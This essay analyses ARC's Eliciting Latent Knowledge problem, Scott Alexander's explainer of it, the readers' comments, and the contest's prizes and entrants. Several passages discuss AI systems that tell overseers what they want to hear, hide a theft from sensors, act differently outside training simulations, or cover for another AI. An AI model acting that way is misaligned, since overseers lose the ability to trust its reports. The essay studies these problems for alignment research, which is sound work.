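Contrast-consistent search, an early method from 2022, looks for a pattern in the activations that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. It needs no labels, so labelling errors can't affect it. But a person who thinks the diamond is safe also rejects the statement that it isn't, so a pattern that tracks what a person would believe (a simulator) can pass the same test as one that tracks what the AI knows (a translator).

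In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues studied "quirky" language models, which they had trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. Because the researchers know what the model should be able to answer, they can check whether a method recovers the model's knowledge when its answer is false. Friedl and colleagues recommend more work with models that have hidden knowledge, to stress-test elicitation methods.

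*Activation oracles* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, describes a tool closer to ARC's reporter, a language model trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. It learns from examples, and researchers can check its answers only where they have an independent way of knowing what the activations contain. Success in those cases would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the tool reports knowledge that nobody can check.

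A reporter with excellent average accuracy might still fail to protect the vault. Suppose it catches 9,999 of every 10,000 plans that would fool the camera. If the search covers a million such plans, the reporter will approve about 100 of them. All 100 produce footage that looks right, so the search may choose one. The same reporter could be very useful for checking a system that proposes only a few plans and doesn't search for the ones that look best. Accuracy on a fixed set of questions is better evidence of how the reporter would perform with that system than of how it would perform against the search.

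Researchers at Anthropic made a related distinction in 2026 when they chose problems for automated alignment research. They preferred failures with public benchmarks, such as the MASK deception benchmark, and contrasted these with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. They cited a warning that an automated researcher could be dangerous on such tasks because people might not notice its errors. A model's score on a deception benchmark can improve without showing whether the model would be honest about a theft that left no trace.

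ARC has run experiments on real language models too, but on a different part of its programme. It tried to estimate the probability that small models would produce certain rare outputs. According to ARC, a method inspired by its work on explanations did better than simple sampling, but no better than searching for inputs that trigger the rare behaviour. ARC still sees theoretical cases where such a search would fail, and under its worst-case standard those cases are reason enough to keep working on explanations.

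## What readers' comments show about how the explainer was understood

Alexander wrote the explainer for lay readers, and the few hundred comments on it give some idea of what they understood. The rough totals below come from a hand count that includes each reader's point once, however many replies it drew. It leaves out jokes, thanks and side conversations, such as one about the plural of "corpus". Some comments could fit in more than one row, so another person's totals might differ by a third.

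| Kind of comment | Rough number | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| New proposal | Just over 20 | Reward a second AI only for catching the first one cheating |
| Point grasped and restated | 15 | Employees can get paid for being useful or for looking useful |
| Correction to the post | 10 | The mirror example comes from a published paper |
| Misunderstanding of the problem | 8 | An AI that accepts a photo of a diamond can't be very intelligent |
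| Mirror question tried on a GPT model | 7 | The model predicts seven years of bad luck |

The counts don't measure what share of readers understood the post, because few readers comment and those who do are self-selected. They leave out readers who followed everything and had nothing to add, as well as those who gave up halfway. Some commenters also weren't lay readers. One had entered ARC's contest, and another had recently finished a doctorate in machine learning. Still, when several people have trouble with the same passage, the writing may be the cause.

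Alexander seems to have replied at least once, answering "Thanks, fixed" when a reader pointed out a missing word in his sentence about the contest being over. No commenter claimed to work for ARC, so readers mostly corrected each other.

### Corrections to the post

A commenter who called *TruthfulQA* "our paper" wrote that the mirror example came from it. Others questioned Alexander's advice, at the end of the post, that people with ideas go to the AI Alignment Forum. One reader quoted the forum's rule that only established researchers can take part directly, and dropped a plan to repost a comment there. Others recommended that people post on LessWrong, where the forum's members would probably see their ideas.

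The longest technical dispute was about reinforcement learning. Alexander describes training as telling an AI "more like this" for examples of things done right and "less like this" for examples of things done wrong. One reader objected that this was supervised learning, in which a system trains on correct answers. The reader thought that in reinforcement learning the feedback comes from the machine itself, as when AlphaZero plays against itself.

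That definition is wrong, because people can supply the rewards too. Another reader gave a better definition, in which the system gets feedback on how good its answer was but not on what the right answer would have been. In the mirror dialogue, the trainer marks the AI's own answers right or wrong, so Alexander's label is defensible.

A third reader partly agreed with the objection and used Super Mario to explain the difference between supervised learning and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, designers could record people playing the game and train a network to copy their move in each frame. In reinforcement learning, they could let the network play by itself and reward the moves it makes just before it collects a coin.

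A fourth commenter thought that Alexander's wording invited the objection but that he had a real technique in mind, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the scores, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This resembles ARC's vault, where a model imitates human ratings and a search looks for plans that the model rates highly. The discussion ended without an announced correction. Alexander's argument doesn't depend on what the training is called, since in either kind the scores can come from people who have made a mistake.

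More seriously, at least four readers noticed that anyone running a simulated vault already knows where the diamond is. One compared the story to asking whether AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had really won its practice games or had just taped a picture of a winning board to a camera. The same reader doubted there could be enough human judges to score all the simulations. This reader seems to blame ARC for the confusing set-up, but Alexander added the simulations.

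A participant in the contest's question thread, who had ARC's own text, similarly asked why the designers couldn't ignore the sensors and score the AI on whether the diamond was in the room. The participant conceded that this would work only in simulated training. This was a proposal for ARC to answer, whereas Alexander's readers had found a gap in his story. One of those readers also gave an answer to the proposal, that an AI might recognise a simulation and behave differently outside it, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently outside emissions tests.

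### Asking GPT-3 about the mirror

Alexander hadn't tried asking a language model to tell the truth about broken mirrors, so his readers did.

| What the reader asked | What the model produced |
|---|---|
| A request to "please tell me the truth" | Nobody really knows; some say seven years of bad luck, others a lifetime |
| The same request in OpenAI's question-and-answer setting | Seven years of bad luck |
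| A plain question, then whether breaking a mirror actually causes bad luck | It is said to bring seven years of bad luck; no scientific evidence that it does |
| A question to "Jim", a knowledgeable and educated person | Seven years of bad luck |
| A question to Jim, now a rationalist who hates superstition | Seven years of bad luck in three tries out of five |
| A question to "Alice", a scientist, about whether the belief is true | Probably not, for lack of scientific evidence |

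These tests were casual because most of these readers posted a single answer, and, as one commenter pointed out, GPT-3 could give different people different answers to the same prompt.

The results give some support to Alexander's guess that the model "knows" the superstition is false, because it could answer correctly when asked whether the belief was true. But a scientist in a story would also deny the superstition, and the tests can't rule out that the model was only predicting what Alice would say.

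The reader who tested Jim thought it was cheating to mention superstition in the prompt, because whoever writes the prompt has to know in advance which mistake the model will make. ELK has the same problem, because designers can't warn the reporter about a trick nobody has recognised.

Another reader told GPT-3 to give the right answer when it was known and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-3 still answered that Athens was founded in 753 BC, the legendary date of Rome's founding.

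One late commenter posted a long, sensible answer to the broken-mirror question from an apparently newer model, including advice on clearing up the glass. The commenter lost interest in the post because its first premise was wrong, and took the mirror example as a claim about what language models get wrong. Alexander meant it to illustrate a kind of training failure that could persist after developers fixed this particular mistake.

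### Knowing the truth and telling it

One reader thought the argument must contain a mistake, because if training a system to tell the truth were so hard, people shouldn't have a concept of truth either. Another replied that the reporter would certainly have the concept, and that the difficulty was getting honest answers from it. The first reader answered that the examples with text predictors were then misleading, because GPT-3's problem was that it lacked the concept.

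The complaint is fair, because in the mirror section the AI may learn a rule that merely agrees with the truth on the training examples, while in the vault section it knows the truth but people can't extract it. A further reply made a distinction both readers needed, between truth as an accurate account of reality and truth as what somebody honestly believes. ELK is mainly about getting the AI to report what it believes.

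Another commenter objected to the word "superintelligent". They argued that any moderately intelligent person would know that letting thieves tape photos to a security camera was the wrong solution, so an AI that allowed it was just an expensive security system that didn't work. Someone replied that the AI knows what happened but doesn't care about telling people, "less like a dumb human, more like a psychopath". The objector then asked how anyone could distinguish such an AI from one that was too stupid to notice.

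Astral Codex Ten's post has no good answer to that question, because Alexander replaced ARC's predictor with an agent and assumed what it knows. His comparison with a psychopath also adds a motive that a human simulator doesn't need.

Many of the readers' own comparisons also involved motives. Readers mentioned dictators surrounded by yes-men, Enron executives telling investors what they wanted to hear, and children lying to their parents. Two readers quoted Alexander's sentence about an AI that says what it thinks humans "want to hear" and replied that people had long known how to deal with this. One thought most parents managed it without much trouble.

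The other reader recommended copying good managers, who get rid of anyone who always agrees with them. The vault's owners could ask the AI for a weakness in their security system, check whether it was real, and switch the AI off if it couldn't find one. That might catch an AI that just tells them what they want to hear, but it tests only discoveries the owners can confirm afterwards. An AI could pass every time and still report that the diamond was safe after a theft nobody could detect.

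One reader made a more accurate comparison by adapting the old puzzle about two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. A traveller who doesn't know which is which can ask either guard what the other would say, and then do the opposite. The reader suggested that ELK is like having a truthful guard who will only tell you what Bob, an ordinary, fallible person, would say. Bob is usually right, so reversing his answers doesn't help, but you can't rely on them either when somebody has fooled him. The reader couldn't find a way to cancel out Bob's errors, but the comparison describes a human simulator very well.

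### The head as a debugging tool

A software developer's first reaction was that ELK would be "a great debugging tool". Machine-learning systems are hard to inspect, so making them easier to inspect would help programmers improve them, even if it did nothing to stop a superintelligence. Alexander encourages this reading by suggesting that people ask an AI about the consequences of its actions and retrain it if the answers are bad.

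Debugging is a less demanding use than ARC's. A programmer can benefit from a tool that is right most of the time, and can often check a reported bug by running the code. But a human simulator would help little even here, because it would report only the bugs the programmer would have inferred from the same evidence. The developer understood why people would want a truthful head but didn't mention how hard it is to train one.

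### New proposals

Just over 20 readers proposed ways to get honest answers or do without them. Several of these ideas would have been familiar to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). According to its account of the contest, most of the 197 proposals explored approaches ARC had also considered, and it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

One blog reader proposed a debate in which two AIs argue for and against a statement before a human judge, but admitted that this would favour whatever is easier to argue convincingly. A contest participant had asked ARC why debate wouldn't work. Another blog reader wanted to start with weak AIs, so that they would learn to be truthful before they could lie well. In a version of this idea from the contest thread, the designers would punish the reporter for fooling the weakest of several evaluators, then repeat the training with slightly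 stronger evaluators until they reached human level.

Some readers acted as both builder and breaker without using the terms. One suggested adding a second head that tries to steal the diamond in as few steps as possible, reasoning that if it does nothing, the diamond must already be gone. When somebody asked how the designers would train this head, the proposer first replied that it wouldn't matter if the head learned to hack the camera, because hacking is also an action. The proposer then realized that if people already wrongly believed the diamond was in place, the head would have to convince them it had removed a diamond that wasn't there. Avoiding this would require an independent check on the diamond, which the owners lacked.

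The proposer then suggested a stronger sensor that people could see but the AI couldn't. Another reader replied that if the sensor played a part in training, the AI could learn to fool it. If it played no part, people might catch some dishonest AIs but wouldn't be any more likely to get an honest one. A fake diamond made to fool the first camera might also fool the hidden one by accident. This exchange covers the problem with sensors in more depth than the explainer does.

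A third reader imagined identical AIs in two identical vaults, only one of which had ever contained a diamond. The AI in the empty vault would use its own sensors to predict whether the diamond was still in the other vault. Since the diamond was the only difference between the vaults, any difference between the AIs' outputs should reveal whether it was there. The reader saw that this might require a new pair of AIs for every fact. The owners would also need correct answers to train the predictions, which they wouldn't have if a theft left no visible sign.

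### Readers who had ARC's own text

Two of the commonest difficulties appear in ARC's contest thread as well, so Alexander's simplifications can't be their only source.

One participant reported that the robber had confused a group. The robber looked like an outside adversary trying to get past the SmartVault, but the group thought the real concern was an AI that fools people. They also noticed that whether the robber hides the theft behind a screen seemed to depend entirely on what the AI does. This is close to the answer, since the predictor's forecast for each plan includes the robber's behaviour.

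One of Alexander's readers treated the burglary as a contest and suggested rewarding one AI for guarding the diamond and another for stealing it. Karnofsky's summary in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* leaves unclear whether the threat is the robber or the AI, because it says "the robber (or the AI)" might tamper with the cameras. Any version of the burglary story will probably lead some people to think the burglar is the problem.

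Contest participants also wanted to inspect the vault. One suggested a lidar sensor, which measures depth and could detect a flat picture, or a light that would reflect off a real diamond. Another asked why anybody would build a vault too complicated for a person to run. One of the explainer's readers suggested going to look at the diamond, testing the stone, or watching for a thief with a new necklace. This reader added that if no test could ever reveal the theft, it wouldn't matter, because the owners would have something just as good.

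Not caring whether the diamond is real is reasonable, since a perfect copy would do, but the same reasoning fails for the situations the diamond represents. ARC's report begins with cameras that might show happy people whatever was really happening to them, and those people would care about the difference.

People who had read the report shared some of the blog commenters' objections to ARC's standard of proof. One blog commenter parodied the breaker with a plan to build a Lego house from the instructions. In the parody, ARC replies that the roof might leak and ruin the manual, and later that an earthquake might strike the nuclear shelter where the builder has taken the Lego. The commenter wanted ARC to state the odds that each proposal would fail. A contest entrant made the same request in a friendlier way in a review of the report, posted under ARC's announcement at least nine months after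 the report came out. The entrant found it strange to reject a proposal because of one counterexample and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduced the risk.

Alexander leaves out the rule that a counterexample only has to be coherent, which may have made the breaker's objections seem more arbitrary. But the entrant knew the rules and still wasn't persuaded, so some of the resistance is to the worst-case method itself.

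### The missing introduction

The same reviewer thought the report read like a paper without an introduction or a discussion section. People had asked whether ELK was the whole alignment problem, where the predictor was supposed to come from, and whether the reporter would have to be superintelligent too. Another reviewer, writing under ARC's announcement, argued that ELK doesn't work well on its own as an introduction, and recommended reading Christiano's post on his research methodology first. A third reviewer praised the report but stopped after a few pages because reading it took so much effort.

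Alexander's explainer supplies some of the missing context by starting with an AI that might be dangerous and asking why people can't simply question it. Readers learn what a truthful reporter would be for before reading about the translator and the simulator. One commenter asked him to keep writing such explanations because they were so helpful. The developer who thought of debugging also saw a practical use for the idea immediately.

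But the explainer doesn't cover how ELK fits into ARC's wider plan, and some of the same questions came up in its comments. A reader who had expected a narrower problem asked whether ELK was just AI alignment under another name. Someone replied that it more or less was, because an unaligned AI that can lie successfully will usually do so at least some of the time, and ELK is an attempt to make sure it can't.

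Others discussed whether people could trust the reporter. One reader hoped the reporter would stay on people's side because it controlled only a printer, while the main AI had robot bodies and could do without them. Another replied that if both had similar bad goals, the reporter would have a reason to cover for the main AI even without a reward. Someone in the same discussion joked about this concern, "The AI has investigated the AI and found no evidence of wrongdoing."

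## Whether the blog brought outsiders into the contest

Alexander published the explainer five months after the contest closed, so it can't have brought in any of the 197 proposals ARC received. In its note on the first round, ARC offered to look at promising ideas that people emailed after the deadline and said it might consider them for a prize, but anyone who took up that offer in July had missed the contest. One person who commented on the explainer had entered, but they could have heard about the contest elsewhere.

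That leaves the January notice, which is easy to miss. *ELK*, an entry in an independent index of the Astral Codex Ten archive, dates the term's first appearance on the blog to 26 July 2022, probably because Alexander wrote "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" in full in January.

### What the notice offered

In a short, three-paragraph notice in Astral Codex Ten's Open Thread 207, Alexander told readers that ARC was awarding between $5,000 and $50,000, "and maybe also job offers", for clever ways to get an AI to tell the truth in a contrived story about a diamond theft. He wrote that the contest was "secretly" an attempt to get people learning about ARC's ideas and to see whether those people would suit alignment research. ARC was therefore very open to dumb questions and to entrants' requests to be walked through the material.

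He then relayed that Mark Xu thought a good fit would be someone with a relatively technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in mathematics or computer science, who hadn't really engaged with alignment before. Xu thought that person would be able to understand the question in 10 to 20 hours and have a plausible answer in another 10.

Xu's wording matches a comment by an ARC employee under Karnofsky's post of 5 January. The employee wrote that producing a decent proposal in about 30 hours was a sign that somebody might be good at alignment research, but that taking longer was not a sign of the opposite. Alexander left out this second point, and without it a slow but capable reader might have taken 30 hours as a cut-off and given up. For people who had already thought a lot about alignment, the employee's equivalent sign was a decent proposal in two to eight hours, and the employee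 expected many working researchers to be able to produce one in less than an hour.

The word "secretly" is a joke, since the Alignment Research Center openly stated in its announcement that "a major purpose of the contest" was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. Alexander left out the deadline and the standard a proposal had to meet, so readers had to follow his links to find out whether there was still time to enter.

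### Karnofsky's pitch

One of those links went to Karnofsky's post *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, which Alexander seems to have relied on heavily. Karnofsky writes of trying to get an AI to "tell the truth" in a "contrived hypothetical situation", which is close to the notice's wording, and Xu's description comes from the comments on that post. The notice largely passed Karnofsky's pitch on to another audience.

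Karnofsky thought the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire, but he argued that it was worth entering even for those who would never work there. He thought uncertainty about the difficulty of the alignment problem was holding up other work on AI risk, because many people with money or time to give couldn't tell what would help. He wanted more of them to try a small piece of the research themselves before deciding what to support.

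He wrote that ELK suited this because the field was too new to require much background reading, and because an entrant only had to make one move in a game and think of the reply, with several examples to learn from. He had asked many naive questions himself while reading a draft of the report, including why some very basic steps wouldn't solve the problem. The authors had assumed that readers would work this out, and they changed the text after he asked.

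Karnofsky said the contest was not fun "the way Minecraft is", and he expected most players to spend more than half their time on the rules. He thought many people would lack the background to follow the report. But ARC was worried that potentially good recruits were ruling themselves out because they overestimated the experience they needed. Karnofsky thought a general technical background was probably very important for anyone hoping to be hired, but a background in alignment was not.

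Karnofsky's short summary of the problem, like the July explainer, merges the system that runs the vault with the reporter. It describes using rewards to train an AI to tell the truth about whether the robber took the diamond. His long appendix is much better, since it mostly excerpts ARC's report and includes the prediction model and the human ratings. Karnofsky also explains in plain terms why a truthful reporter and a human simulator can pass the same tests. A reader who followed the link in January therefore got an account closer to ARC's than the one Alexander wrote six months later.

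### The rules and the money

ARC promised $5,000 for any proposal that survived all the counterexamples ARC had published. The top prize of $50,000 was for an idea ARC hadn't considered that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to defeat. Amounts in between could go to new counterexamples, to entries that clarified some part of the problem, or to promising ideas ARC already knew, so an outsider didn't need an original idea to win.

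Entrants filled in a document template and shared it with ARC. They could email a rough outline first and get a short verdict, such as "This might qualify" with a note on what to fix, though ARC warned that it might run out of time if it received more submissions than expected. Late entrants were at a disadvantage because each proposal had to address any counterexample ARC had already posted in the comments on its announcement. Readers who came through the notice arrived two weeks into the contest, so they had to address any posted by then.

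The Alignment Research Center's prize results give the final figures:

| Award | Number | Amount each | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prizes | 32 | $5,000 to $20,000 | $250,000 |
| Honourable mentions | 24 | $1,000 | $24,000 |
| All awards | 56 | | $274,000 |

ARC reports a total of $274,000 but no subtotals. The 24 honourable mentions were worth $1,000 each, which leaves $250,000 for the 32 prizes. In the explainer, Alexander attributes the whole $274,000 to the prizes. This mistake raises the average prize from about $7,800 to about $8,600 and leaves out the 24 people or teams who received honourable mentions, but it doesn't affect the rest of his post.

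Nobody won $50,000. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, 25 forecasters put the chance of a prize that size at 31% (*Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?*, 2022). The question resolved "No" on 9 March, which is further evidence that the final results came out that month.

When ARC announced the contest, it gave retroactive prizes to four people who had already sent in ideas: $5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit. These seem to be separate from the $274,000, because $3,000 and $2,000 fit neither kind of award in the final results. If all four are separate, ARC awarded $285,000 in total.

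In the first round, ARC evaluated 30 distinct proposals submitted by 25 people before 14 January and awarded $70,000. ARC reported eight winners, but its list contains only seven different people, because Jacob Hilton appears once alone and once with Holly Mandel. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned another $15,000 if he hadn't been on ARC's board.

### What the timing can show

If the notice appeared on about 17 January, most of the proposals came after it:

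| | 3 to 13 January | 14 January to 15 February |
|---|---:|---:|
| Days | 11 | 33 |
| Proposals | 30 | 167 |
| Proposals per day | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Prizes | about 7 | about 25 |
| Prize money | $70,000 | $180,000 |

The right-hand column shows the final totals minus the first-round figures. It includes the roughly three days before the notice appeared. It may also overstate the increase slightly, because ARC counted "distinct" proposals in the first round and may not have merged similar ones in the final count.

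Proposals arrived nearly twice as fast in the second period. The notice may have contributed, but an increase would be likely even without it, because people tend to submit close to a deadline. Anyone who heard about the contest on its first day but worked until February also counts as a late entrant.

The time needed to write a proposal makes this worse. Karnofsky estimated that his own entries took him 20 to 30 hours. Someone who started on 5 January, worked two hours an evening and needed 30 hours would have finished around 19 January, five days too late for the first round. The second period therefore contains many of the people Karnofsky persuaded, including some who started at once. A reader who started on 17 January and worked at the same rate would have finished at the end of the month, when ARC had originally planned to close the contest.

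Under ARC's original rules, the contest would probably close at the end of January, but it could close earlier if ARC received more submissions than expected, or later if it received fewer. One participant wrote that this made it harder to commit, since the contest might end before they had finished, and thought Karnofsky's endorsement made an early end more likely. ARC extended the deadline to 15 February, and had announced the change by 26 January, when it named the first-round winners. The extra two weeks would have increased the number of late proposals even if Alexander had never mentioned the contest.

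Word seems to have been spreading in other ways. The Metaculus question opened on 16 January, probably the day before the notice. By then, Karnofsky's post had been on the Effective Altruism Forum for 11 days.

The success rate doesn't show whether the blog brought in outsiders either. About 23% of first-round proposals won a prize, compared with about 15% of later ones. Newcomers from a popular blog might have lowered the rate, but so might rushed entries or the counterexamples that ARC kept adding to the list. ARC also admits that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest.

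### Newcomers who described taking part

Karnofsky had asked people who tried the contest to comment on how much time they spent and how far they got. One commenter on his post suggested that they also describe their background, and several did. One was a software engineer with about 15 years of experience, almost none of it in machine learning. This person had spent about eight hours on the report, could follow the opening easily and much of the rest with difficulty, and planned to take a day off work to look for an idea. They mentioned that they "occasionally read terrifying essays about AI", so they may have read Astral Codex Ten, but many other sites also publish such essays.

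A machine-learning engineer came up with two strategies after two hours of reading. They seemed so easy that the engineer suspected a misunderstanding and was reluctant to submit them for fear of wasting ARC's time. Others in the discussion, including someone from ARC, urged the engineer to send them in. Karnofsky had described this kind of hesitation, and the notice's line about dumb questions might have helped people like this engineer. But ARC and Karnofsky had made the same invitation in nearly the same words, so an entrant who felt encouraged by it could have seen it in any of the three places.

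Ajeya Cotra, the report's third author, had a computer science degree and could talk to Christiano regularly. She estimated that she would have needed about 10 hours to read the report and come up with an initial idea, and another 10 to turn it into a full proposal, with about an even chance of winning $5,000. That works out at 40 hours per prize, or $125 an hour. Most entrants did worse, since only about one proposal in six won a prize.

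One pseudonymous entrant had no experience in AI safety but had worked on exploiting unexpected behaviour in complex technical systems. They were considering a career change and wanted to know where they would stand on alignment after thinking about it for 100 hours. They submitted a proposal in January. ARC commented briefly on the entrant's account of working through the report, but not on the proposal itself, and didn't answer a follow-up message. The entrant later asked on LessWrong whether their analysis had been "Not Even Wrong", meaning too confused to deserve a reply.

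In the answers, one person advised against reading anything into the silence, and another listed places where they could not follow the argument. The entrant concluded that a lack of feedback meant little because ARC had hundreds of submissions to handle. ARC had warned that it might not be able to answer everyone. According to the notice, it was also happy to explain things to people, but this entrant, who came from outside the field and took the problem seriously, got very little explanation. It is unclear from the account how the entrant found the contest.

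Another newcomer, who had been on LessWrong for "like a month", thanked ARC for an award and wrote that it made them want to try harder at ELK. The blog probably did not bring this person in, because they seem to have been working on ELK before the contest opened and at least two weeks before the notice. They were writing under the contest announcement, and went on to dispute a counterexample ARC had already published to one of their ideas, so the award was probably one of the four retroactive prizes. Someone new to LessWrong is also not necessarily new to machine learning.

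In the comments on the first-round results, which the Alignment Research Center published on 26 January, someone who hadn't won reported spending a lot of time in blind alleys but also learning "a few basics of modern ML in the process". This person sounds like an outsider, but doesn't mention where they heard of the contest.

The clearest account of how anyone got involved describes conversations in Berkeley, not a blog. It comes from a review posted under the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, written by an entrant who had just moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety. ELK was one of the main topics of conversation there in January and February 2022. People compared training strategies over lunch and dinner and went on weekend retreats devoted to the problem. The reviewer persuaded a friend from an effective altruism group at Penn to come to Berkeley and work on it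 too. The friend later moved there and was working at Anthropic by the time of the review.

The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500. If entrants throughout the contest averaged about 1.2 proposals each, as they did in the first round, the 197 proposals would have come from roughly 164 people. Some of them could easily have followed the link from Astral Codex Ten, but none of the people quoted here mentions the blog.

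### The named winners

ARC's final results credit 32 people, one of them only as "P", under six approaches. That number matches the 32 prizes only by coincidence, because some people worked in teams and Karnofsky is listed although he couldn't accept any money. The list also omits two first-round winners, Scott Viteri and Holly Mandel, who bring the total to 34. ARC doesn't give the final amount each person won, and some of the 34 may have received only honourable mentions.

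| What is known about them | People |
|---|---|
| ARC judged their first-round proposals worth a prize | Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Holden Karnofsky, Holly Mandel, Jacob Hilton, Maria Shakhova, "P", Sam Marks, Scott Viteri |
| They had worked on or discussed ELK before the contest opened | Carl Shulman, John Maxwell, Ramana Kumar |
| They already worked in AI safety | Abram Demski, Beth Barnes, Mary Phuong, Nate Thomas, Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma |
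| None of the above is established | Adam Jermyn, Andreas Robinson, Bryan Chen, Curtis Huebner, Derek Shiller, Edmund Mills, Gabor Fuisz, Gary Dunkerley, Hoagy Cunningham, James Lucassen, James Payor, Kevin Wang, Nicholas Schiefer, Oam Patel, Simon Skade, Stefan Schouten, Thane Ruthenis |

The eight people in the first row had submitted proposals before the notice appeared. Of the three people in the second row, Shulman had commented on the report before ARC published it, and Maxwell and Kumar had won retroactive prizes. Six others could have seen the notice, but they weren't outsiders. Krakovna, Phuong and Varma were safety researchers at DeepMind, Demski worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnes had worked on alignment at OpenAI, and Thomas ran Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

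That leaves 17 people, half of those named, whom the notice could have brought into the field. The true number is probably much smaller, because some of them may already have been working on alignment and others may have come through Karnofsky's post or through friends. At least one, Jermyn, came from another subject, astrophysics. But Marks, who won the largest first-round prize, was studying for a doctorate in mathematics, so people with the kind of training Xu described were finding the contest before Alexander mentioned it.

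The list of winners is also a poor guide to how many newcomers entered, because experience helps people win. Someone on LessWrong had noted of an earlier alignment prize that, as far as they could tell, all the winners either worked on alignment full time or had funding to concentrate on it. If the notice brought in people with a technical degree and no knowledge of the field, most of them probably wrote proposals that were among the roughly 140 that won nothing. ARC didn't publish those proposals or the names of the people who sent them, though it encouraged entrants to post their own.

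### What data would settle it

ARC must once have had much of the information needed, because every entrant shared a document with it by email. The dates of first messages would show whether more new people began writing after 17 January. First messages would be more useful than finished proposals, because rough outlines arrive much sooner and are less likely to bunch up at the deadline. Karnofsky also let readers fill in a form instead of commenting on his post, and the answers may still exist. Visitor statistics for the contest page would show how many people arrived from Astral Codex Ten, but not how many of them entered.

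The most direct way to find out would be to ask the entrants where they first heard of the contest. They would also have to estimate how likely they were to have heard of it without the blog, since a reader who followed the blog's link but had friends at the Berkeley retreats would probably have found out within days anyway.

In a comment on the first-round results, Dalrymple estimated that he would have been about half as likely to think of his prizewinning idea if he hadn't first read a comment by Viteri. He therefore suggested giving Viteri 25% of the prize, and believed that ARC had done so. The figure comes from the Shapley value, a rule for sharing a reward among people who produced it together, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined in. Viteri's comment adds nothing if it comes first and ½ if it comes second, because it then raises the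 chance of the idea from one half to certainty. The average of 0 and ½ is ¼, or 25%.

The same rule would apply to an entrant who came through the notice. If *p* is the chance that this person would have entered without it, then:

the notice's share of the credit = (1 − *p*) / 2

For someone in Berkeley who heard about ELK constantly, *p* is close to 1 and the notice deserves almost no credit. If a mathematics graduate's only contact with alignment was a weekly open thread, *p* may be close to 0, and the notice and the entrant would each deserve about half the credit. Nobody has published an estimate of *p* for any entrant, or a count of how many entrants came through the link.
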